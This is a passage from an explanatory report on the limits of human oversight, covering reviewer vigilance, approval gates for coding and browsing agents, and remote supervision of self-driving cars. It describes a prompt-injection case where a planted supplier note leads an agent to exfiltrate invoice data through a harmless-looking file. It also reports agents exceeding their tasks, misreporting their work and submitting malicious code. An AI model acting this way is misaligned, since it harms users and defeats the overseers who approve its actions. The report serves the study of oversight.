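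In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024), 208 people searched for a T with help from a simulated model, which drew a box around the letter it had supposedly identified. The model's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95%. When the box surrounded an L and the image contained no T, participants could see the mistake by looking at that one letter, but they accepted the wrong box more often when the model was 95% accurate than when it was 50% accurate. This result is tentative, because each person in the 95% group saw only two such errors, and a similar trend in a follow-up experiment was not statistically significant. When the model overlooked a T, participants found it less often than people who had worked without any model in a separate experiment.

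Telling people after every case whether they were right can make the prevalence effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found larger threshold shifts with such feedback, probably because the feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Jeremy Wolfe's group to reduce the effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people detect more of the rare ones, and they also increased false alarms, as a lower threshold would.

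A change in threshold may not fully explain why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people at 10% and 50% prevalence and attributed most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If they are right, shorter work shifts might help where changing people's expectations does not.

### What a second reviewer adds

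If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, both will miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors, so together they catch 84%.

Some errors are harder for everyone to catch, so misses usually overlap. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024) had people search the same images twice without telling them which ones were repeats (*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*). With 18 letters in an image, people missed 41% of the targets the first time, 36% the second time and 20% both times. If the misses had been independent, people would have missed only 15% both times. Two detectors that each catch 60% of errors would together catch about 79% if their misses overlapped to the same degree, a correlation of about 0.22. The overlap between two different people could be smaller, or it could be larger if both read the same misleading summary, up to the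 point where the second reviewer would catch nothing new.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Adding more reviewers of the same kind may do little to catch such errors, and a checklist of what a paper should contain might help more. Litvak did not measure false positives, which also accumulate as reviewers are added.

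How two reviewers combine their decisions therefore matters as much as how many errors each one catches. The table assumes each reviewer catches 60% of errors, wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs and makes mistakes independently of the other.

| Rule | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden | Error rate after review, from 20% | Error rate after review, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 60% | 3% | 10.4% | 4.9% |
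| Two reviewers, either can override | 84% | 5.9% | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 36% | 0.09% | 12.9% | 3.3% |

On the 5% system, letting a second reviewer override alone produces worse results than no review, while requiring agreement cuts errors by a third. The AI Act's rule for biometric identification lets either person block a match, which is sensible if wrongly identifying someone is much worse than missing a true match.

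Majority voting among independent, equally accurate reviewers reduces misses only when each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. If three reviewers each miss 40% of errors, the majority misses 35%, but if each misses 60%, the majority misses 65%. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that pooling the judgements of people who labelled images generally reduced misses, except in a condition with 10% prevalence where individuals missed more than half the targets. The prevalence effect can therefore remove the benefit of a vote in the cases where an organisation most wants a second opinion.

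### How many cases people can check

The work arriving each hour is the number of cases multiplied by the minutes each one takes. If 200 cases arrive per hour and each takes 3 minutes, checking them takes 600 minutes, or ten people working without a break. Spending ten seconds on each of Robin's 5 million daily picks would take about 13,900 hours a day, or more than 1,700 eight-hour shifts.

A human check that is fast enough on a quiet day can come too late on a busy one, even when reviewers are below full capacity, because cases arrive unevenly and form queues. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and one reviewer, the average wait is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) times the average time per case, where *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that is busy. If cases take 3 minutes on average, the average wait is 12 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and 57 minutes at 95%.

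Better accuracy does not remove the limit if it leads an organisation to process more cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications after AI speeds up their preparation. If better screening halves the error rate, harmful approvals still rise by 50%, since 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. The paper also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as the AI becomes more accurate.

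A better display can save time without improving detection. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that people use to check an agent working in a web browser. Their 12 participants found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. In the formula, such a tool reduces the minutes per case and leaves *d* roughly unchanged.

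When there are too many cases to check, reviewing a random half gives half the benefit or half the damage of reviewing them all. Selecting cases that are more likely to be wrong can turn a harmful check into a useful one. For example, the 1% system makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs. If software flags 300 outputs that contain 60 of those errors, the error rate in the flagged group is 20%. The original overseer would fix 24 errors and spoil about 7 correct outputs, reducing the total number of errors from 100 to about 83. Checking all 10,000 outputs would have raised it to 357. At 3 minutes per case, the selective check takes 15 hours instead of 500.

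The overseer never sees the other 40 errors. In the SNAP simulation, even software that flagged every error it could detect missed some types of error entirely. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raised the number of jurisdictions that met their target from 21 to 27.

### Experiments on people and AI together

Experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together can test whether combining them usually helps. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores.

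Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person lowered the AI's performance when the AI was the stronger of the two (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the analysis produced both outcomes with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People identified birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so following the AI every time would have been better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In the formula, such people have a higher *d* and a lower *f*.

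Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) later repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find studies and extract the results. It covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier set. People working with AI again outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever of the two performed better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second result comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this could reflect other features of those experiments, since the researchers compared existing studies and did not assign the division of labour themselves.

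Both analyses are evidence against the assumption that adding a person will make a strong AI system more accurate. They do not show whether oversight reduces severe harm, because many of the experiments measure overall accuracy. An overseer who raised the number of errors from 100 to 357 while cutting harm by a quarter would count as a failure on that measure. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2024 analysis and say that people may still be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors.

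In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, whereas many overseers intervene only occasionally. The experiments were also too small to reveal much about rare disasters. Some tested people on as few as 15 images, others on as many as 500. An error that occurs once in 10,000 cases would have only about a 5% chance of appearing among 500.

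## Approving a software agent's actions before they happen

An approval gate lets a reviewer stop a software agent's mistake before it has any effect, but only if the reviewer spots it. A coding agent may ask for dozens of approvals in a session, nearly all of them for harmless actions, so dangerous requests are rare, and people tend to miss rare errors.

### What triggers a request and what the person sees

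Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it stops before running a command or changing a file, and the user allows or rejects the action. It can read and search files without approval, because these actions change nothing. Users can write rules that always allow certain commands, such as running a code formatter.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes using an AI classifier instead of the user to approve or block an agent's actions. Edits inside the project folder go ahead without review because the user can reverse them later. The classifier reviews actions that could do more damage, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

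According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, Microsoft's browsing agent, Magentic-UI, lets the user edit its plan before work starts. The agent must also ask for approval before an irreversible step, such as paying for museum tickets.

Most commercial agents show the user very little when they ask for approval. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical request is one raw command on a single line. Side-by-side comparisons of old and new text are more informative, but products show them mainly for file edits.

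Users also can't always tell from a command what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The study examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 31 of them, the approval request gave the user too little information, and in 80, the agent was running with automatic approval. Some users had turned this on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. Because these are reports of damage, they can't be used to estimate how often approval requests prevented it.

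In the interviews and survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, developers weighed an action's risk and scope, whether it fitted the task, and where the agent was running. The command alone shows little of this, so developers want more information than that.

### Approving steps, plans or standing rules

Approving a plan lets the user correct a misunderstood goal before any work starts, and one decision covers many actions. But the user cannot approve in advance choices that nobody foresaw. Approving each step lets the user see the actual action, but not the earlier steps that may make it harmful.

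In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains the forbidden data.

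Hossain and colleagues tested what reviewers need to see by dividing 80 volunteers among four displays. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
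| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The better displays helped people tell actions they should approve from ones they should block, rather than only making them more suspicious. Sensitivity (*d*′) rose from about 1.3 with the short description to 1.8 with the summary. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary's advantage over the log was 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but the 95% interval ran from 3.8 points worse to 19.7 points better, so the summary may have been no improvement on the log.

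In a test where half the requests were unsafe, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe ones even with the summary. When the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, they approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

The summary also relies on software that tracks where each file's contents came from. A new file inherits the history of every file that went into it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoices. If the record has gaps, the software reports "unknown" rather than assuming the action is safe. In a separate test without reviewers, the software detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A reviewer who relied on the summary would have had no warning of the other 13.

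Users can also set rules in advance, which reduces the number of approval requests. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared this with approving every action. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task.

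People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Those who had first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data blocked about 20 percentage points less. They had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent asked. When asked about overreach, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% among people who approved every action. The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once setup was included.

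The comparison is imperfect because Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, without random assignment. Some people may also have wanted the overreaching actions they approved. Of the 34 people who judged every action, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let it post publicly that they were travelling.

### Anthropic's data on approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as approval requests pile up. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

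Neither figure shows how carefully people checked. If 3% of requests deserved rejection, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. Someone who rejected 3% of requests at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 3% of the bad ones.

The gap between rejection rates for steps and plans also has more than one possible explanation. People may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains many decisions, and users may reject it simply because they would prefer another approach. If each of 16 steps had an independent 3% chance of displeasing the user, 1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> = 39% of plans would contain at least one such step. A user who read steps and plans with equal care could therefore produce both of Anthropic's figures.

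Measuring whether reviewers pay attention requires planting an error for them to catch. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to use Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

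The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in six cases the reverse happened.

By these counts, the testers would have added little to the classifier. They blocked about 15% of the commands it caught but only six (5%) of the 116 it missed. Letting either the testers or the classifier block a command would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

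Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. Approval fatigue is a plausible explanation for the testers' drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Those who had already answered 50 requests may have been the fastest to click through.

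The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some evidence that alertness fades quickly. Participants fixed the inserted error in 12 of 24 tasks that came straight after a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The rarity of bad actions probably contributed as well. Yan's participants, for whom bad actions made up seven of 18 requests, blocked far more of them than Anthropic's testers, who each faced one bad action among many requests. The studies also differed in other ways. For example, Yan described actions in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers had to read commands.

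Anthropic's experiment may underestimate how carefully people check their own work, because the testers were not working on their own code and may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the classifier. The published results show which reviewer caught more dangerous commands, but not which one blocked more safe ones, because they include no false override rates for this experiment.

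Data from real use shows a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks could explain part of the gap.

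Anthropic's earlier figures, from March 2026, were less favourable to the classifier. At the time, users accepted 93% of requests. The classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully checked every action.

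In August, auto mode became the default on individual and team plans. The classifier's 11% miss rate in the August experiment does not prove that it had improved since March, because the experiment used commands written to be clearly dangerous, which are probably easier to recognise than real oversteps.

For many users, the alternative to auto mode was no review. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may come from fatigue.

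### What people miss in a browsing agent's work

Microsoft's three studies of Magentic-UI, each with 12 people, show how errors get past people who are trying to catch them. In the first, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to run three tasks at once. Participants could edit plans, take over the browser and approve consequential actions.

The tasks varied in difficulty. Participants and the agent got one of nine attempts wrong when adding a pizza to an online basket, and five of ten when listing a website's tuna appetisers. They got ten of the 12 completed attempts wrong when working out how much a family of four would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

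In the aquarium task, the agent's most common fault was estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened six times. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. An approval gate on irreversible actions would not have helped, because estimating a price changes nothing outside the agent's own work. The harm would come later, when the family bought the wrong tickets.

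Participants also trusted the agent's account of its actions. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three items as added to the basket. The participant believed it, but the basket held only two.

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised this 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. Each summary was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The same danger exists when people approve plans, because the agent may carry out a sensible plan incorrectly.

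The third study tested the researchers' new display, which linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the agent's record. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the old display and four with the new one. Half of the eight answers were wrong.

When participants correctly identified an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the old, a difference of only two judgements out of 48. When participants missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

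The checklist may have caused some of this false confidence. Researchers filled it in by hand from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. The tracking software that Hossain and colleagues built avoids this problem by recording the agent's actions and ignoring its descriptions of them.

The last two studies tested review after the agent had finished, when people could take several minutes over each answer. A developer who answers dozens of approval requests while doing other work has much less time for each one.

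### How AI help can hide the AI's errors

Help from a model can make people worse at catching that model's mistakes, which is a problem for the obvious remedy of giving the person an AI assistant. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe, whether a model was lying and whether a statement was true. Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley led the research team, which included researchers from Stanford and the UK AI Security Institute.

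Some participants worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet model, each with a short reason, in random order. For each question, the researchers took the most common answer among three people.

Help from Sonnet barely changed people's overall accuracy, which was 62.5% without it and 61.7% with it. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when tested separately, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. On questions that Sonnet got right, their accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points.

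Both results can be true because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions and wrong on 34.7%. The change in overall accuracy is therefore

0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 percentage points

In every 1,000 questions, people with help gave about 48 more correct answers where Sonnet was right and about 56 fewer where it was wrong than people without help. These changes nearly cancel out for someone working alone, but not for an overseer of Sonnet, who adds value only by correcting its errors. In every 1,000 questions, people without help correctly answered about 127 that Sonnet got wrong, while people with help correctly answered only about 71.

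Offering alternatives did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues looked at cases from two of the question sets where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right. Among people who chose from the list, only 11% picked the right answer on one set and 16% on the other.

In the result most relevant to approval gates, people judged detailed plans for unsafe actions by an agent. They recognised 89.7% of these plans as unsafe without help but only 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions, so the share they missed rose from about 10% to 19%. They also became better at recognising safe plans, so a product team that measured only overall accuracy, or only how smoothly safe work was approved, might not notice that people were missing more unsafe plans.

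A second form of help, in which Google's Gemini split each question into smaller parts, had a similar effect. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

Shi and colleagues collected the groups' answers in separate studies and could not establish that people had joined the groups at random, so differences between the groups may account for part of the change. Only 11 people judged agent plans without help. The researchers also sorted questions by how each model answered them in separate tests. On two sets of factual questions, the model in those tests could search the web, while the assistant could not.

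The researchers cite earlier fact-checking work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its evidence but not its verdict. They also suggest asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice. An approval screen could apply the first idea by showing where a file came from and who would receive it, without recommending approval.

### Where approval gates are still useful

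The evidence supports removing approval requests for routine actions, since each request takes time and may reduce the reviewer's attention to the next. Even an unreliable check may be worth having before irreversible actions, which were rare enough in Anthropic's data to ask about individually.

Fewer requests would not be enough, because even testers who saw the dangerous command early in the session blocked it only about one time in six. The person also needs to see the consequences. In Yan's study, a third group was asked to approve only the actions that an AI model had escalated. The model escalated all seven cases of overreach and only three of the 11 legitimate actions, but participants still approved 46% of the overreach.

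Gates are also useful when the decision depends on something only the user knows. In most of the classifier's misses that Anthropic examined in March, the classifier had detected the danger but was wrong about whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) has not said whether it may overwrite the project's history.

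In another incident, a user told an agent to cancel "my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user could have identified the right job at once, but a yes-or-no request showing an unfamiliar command makes poor use of that knowledge. A better request would list the matching jobs and their owners and ask which one to cancel. Similarly, participants in Microsoft's first study wanted to be able to suggest an alternative, as well as accept or reject, when the agent asked for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, so that the agent doesn't try to reach the same result another way.

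People who control other systems can also block an agent's actions before they take effect. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI agent submitted malicious code to an open-source project, and a human maintainer refused it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Automated and human approval can work together. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier should always block certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside service. To carry one out, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally, which takes more deliberate effort than clicking "approve". Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

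## Supervising self-driving vehicles in real time

A software agent can pause until someone approves its next step, but a car in moving traffic usually can't. Companies that run self-driving cars supervise them in three other ways. A safety driver sits in the car and takes over if the software makes a mistake. A remote operator drives the car over a network connection, usually after it gets stuck. A remote assistant answers questions that the car sends, while the software keeps control of the steering and brakes.

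| Arrangement | What prompts the person to act | What it depends on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | The person notices a problem | Constant attention and quick reactions | The person is not watching when a rare error occurs |
| Remote operator | The car is stuck, or someone aboard asks for help | A good view of the surroundings and a fast connection | The person drives into something they did not see or misjudged |
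| Remote assistant | The car sends a question | A car that asks when it should, and a correct answer in time | The car does not ask, or the answer is late or wrong |

### Safety drivers and the decline of vigilance

Safety drivers often get no signal that the software has made a mistake. They have to spend hours watching for something that rarely happens, and people are bad at this. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who was studying why wartime radar operators missed targets, published an experiment in which volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. They had to report the few times it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second.

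Safety drivers face both this decline in vigilance and the prevalence effect. If the software needs correcting once every 10,000 miles and a driver covers 100 miles per shift, the driver will work about 100 shifts between errors, and more as the software improves.

In 2013, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, found that employees riding in its test cars were not always paying attention. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones while the cars drove at up to 56 mph. The company stopped developing features that relied on a driver to take over in an emergency.

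Even an alert driver needs time to respond. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, but times vary widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no urgency.

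At 40 mph, a car travels about 45 metres in 2.5 seconds, the reaction time that US road designers commonly assume. Hard braking adds another 23 metres before the car stops. A driver who took ten seconds to react would travel about 180 metres before touching the brake. Most takeover experiments measure reaction time from when an alarm sounds, so they leave out the time a safety driver needs to notice a mistake without an alarm.

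### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

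The software identified an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting, to avoid braking for false alarms, so the alert to the safety driver sounded only 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. The driver had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about a second before impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but criticised Uber's weak supervision of its drivers and its failure to guard against automation complacency. Uber could check recordings of its drivers but rarely did. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one and switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

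The driver had the power to brake and could have seen the danger, but she did not meet the condition that Sterz and colleagues call self-control. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber.

### Crashes with monitors aboard

More recent data come from Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, which launched in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each accompanied by a safety monitor. Tesla reported 14 crashes in about eight months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Fortune (2026) estimated that the fleet had driven just over 800,000 miles by mid-January, or about 57,000 miles per crash. With so few crashes, the true average could be anywhere from about 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash, allowing for chance alone.

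Human drivers in the US have an estimated one crash about every 200,000 miles, including crashes not reported to the police, according to Electrek, an electric-vehicle news site. Robotaxi crash rates are only roughly comparable, because robotaxis drive in cities while the human figure covers all kinds of roads, and because a company may have to report minor contacts that estimates for human drivers miss. The robotaxis' mileage is also uncertain, with Fortune giving about 700,000 miles by November and Electrek about 500,000. In May 2026, Tesla released descriptions of 17 crashes, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of them.

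The crash rate also doesn't measure how well the monitors performed. If a monitor prevented ten crashes and failed to prevent one, these data would include only the crash that happened.

### Remote operators

Tesla lets remote staff drive its cars at up to 10 mph. It told US lawmakers that this allows it to move a car out of a bad position without waiting for someone to reach it, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026).

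Electrek (2026) reports three crashes in which a remote operator was driving. In July 2025, a Tesla in Austin would not move forward, and the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took control, accelerated, turned left and drove over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph. In January 2026, another monitor asked for help with navigation, and a remote operator drove the car into a construction barricade at 9 mph. The third crash happened later, in Houston.

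According to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*, the safety monitor was behind the wheel in both Austin crashes. Having a second person in a position to intervene did not prevent either crash. The monitors may have assumed that the remote operator could see the obstacle, or they may have had too little time to react.

Remote driving is vulnerable to delay because the operator sees where the car was a moment ago, and commands take time to reach it. In 300 milliseconds, a car moves 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 5.4 metres at 40 mph. Tesla's speed limit therefore reduces the effect of a slow connection, but it does not help an operator whose cameras miss a low kerb. In WIRED's *Tesla Reveals New Details About Robotaxi Crashes*, independent researcher Noah Goodall said the two Austin crashes raise questions about both the delay and what operators can see.

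Tesla has not disclosed how often its remote operators drive, so the crash rate per remote trip is unknown. Three crashes in 100 trips would be much more alarming than three in 100,000.

Other companies avoid remote driving or limit it more strictly. Motional, a US developer of self-driving cars, says remote driving would require a connection with no delay and constantly high quality, which doesn't exist. Its staff can draw a path on a screen for the car to follow, but the car's software does the driving. Waymo says specially trained staff can drive its cars remotely at up to 2 mph, but in February 2026 it said they had done so only in training. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide do use remote driving.

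### Remote assistance

Waymo's remote assistants advise its cars without driving them (Waymo, 2024). When a car meets a confusing situation, it can send a question to a human agent. The software keeps processing sensor data while it waits, and the situation may resolve itself before the agent replies. When an answer arrives, the software considers it along with its other information. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of these situations without help.

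The agents do not watch the cars continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 cars. By November, the fleet had grown to 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). With the same number of agents on duty, there would be one for every 64 cars.

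Remote assistance spares people the long, uneventful monitoring during which safety drivers struggle to stay attentive. But a remote agent normally learns of a problem only when the car sends a request for help. In the Dagstuhl framework, remote assistance resembles handover more than error detection.

The public does not know how often self-driving cars request help from remote operators. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox for this information. All seven refused to provide it, according to his office's March 2026 report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

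Waymo's staffing sets a loose upper limit on how often its agents can help. Seventy agents working around the clock provide 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars complete about 400,000 rides a week, which leaves less than two minutes of agent time per ride. If an average request took 30 seconds and agents never had a break, they could handle at most three or four requests per ride. The real figure could be far lower, and the limit does not show whether agents help with half of rides or one in a hundred.

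That difference matters for safety. If agents gave a harmful answer to one request in 10,000, Waymo would have about 40 harmful answers a week at one request per ride, but only about one every two and a half weeks at one request per 100 rides.

### Delays and overload

Waymo gives a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the US and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. About half of its agents are in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*. The other figures in Markey's report vary:

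- May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst.
- Nuro reported 200 milliseconds.
- Motional reported 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 in the other direction.
- Zoox reported a worst case of 333 milliseconds.
- Aurora and Tesla gave neither an average nor a worst case.

The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no study or federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance. The limit should depend on what the car does while it waits. At 40 mph, a car moves 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, so advice about a fast-changing scene may be out of date when it arrives. If the car has stopped safely, the agent's thinking time and any queue matter much more than network delay.

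Waymo's cars treat traffic lights that have lost power as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a human agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in a day, and the surge of requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for answers that they added to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service in the area.

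If each car in a fleet of 3,000 sends one request an hour that takes an agent 30 seconds to answer, the fleet needs 25 agents. If a power cut makes 800 of those cars send a request every five minutes, it needs 98. With 70 on duty, the queue grows until the surge ends.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue of requests to human agents, but it also removes some human checks when road conditions are unusual. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests looking at how companies sort and assign requests, since a poor system could make delays grow faster than the shortage of agents alone would. Some of the stopped cars were blocking one another, so answering requests in order of arrival might not have cleared the road.

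Remote assistance fails when a car does not wait for help. In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and misinterpreted the collision. It alerted its remote centre but began pulling over without waiting for a reply, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet. In *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, the engineer Philip Koopman uses this case to argue that the car must be able to recognise when it needs help.

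### When the advice is wrong

All seven companies told Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo wrote that its system can reject an agent's suggestions, and Zoox said that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that conflicted with reality or posed a safety risk.

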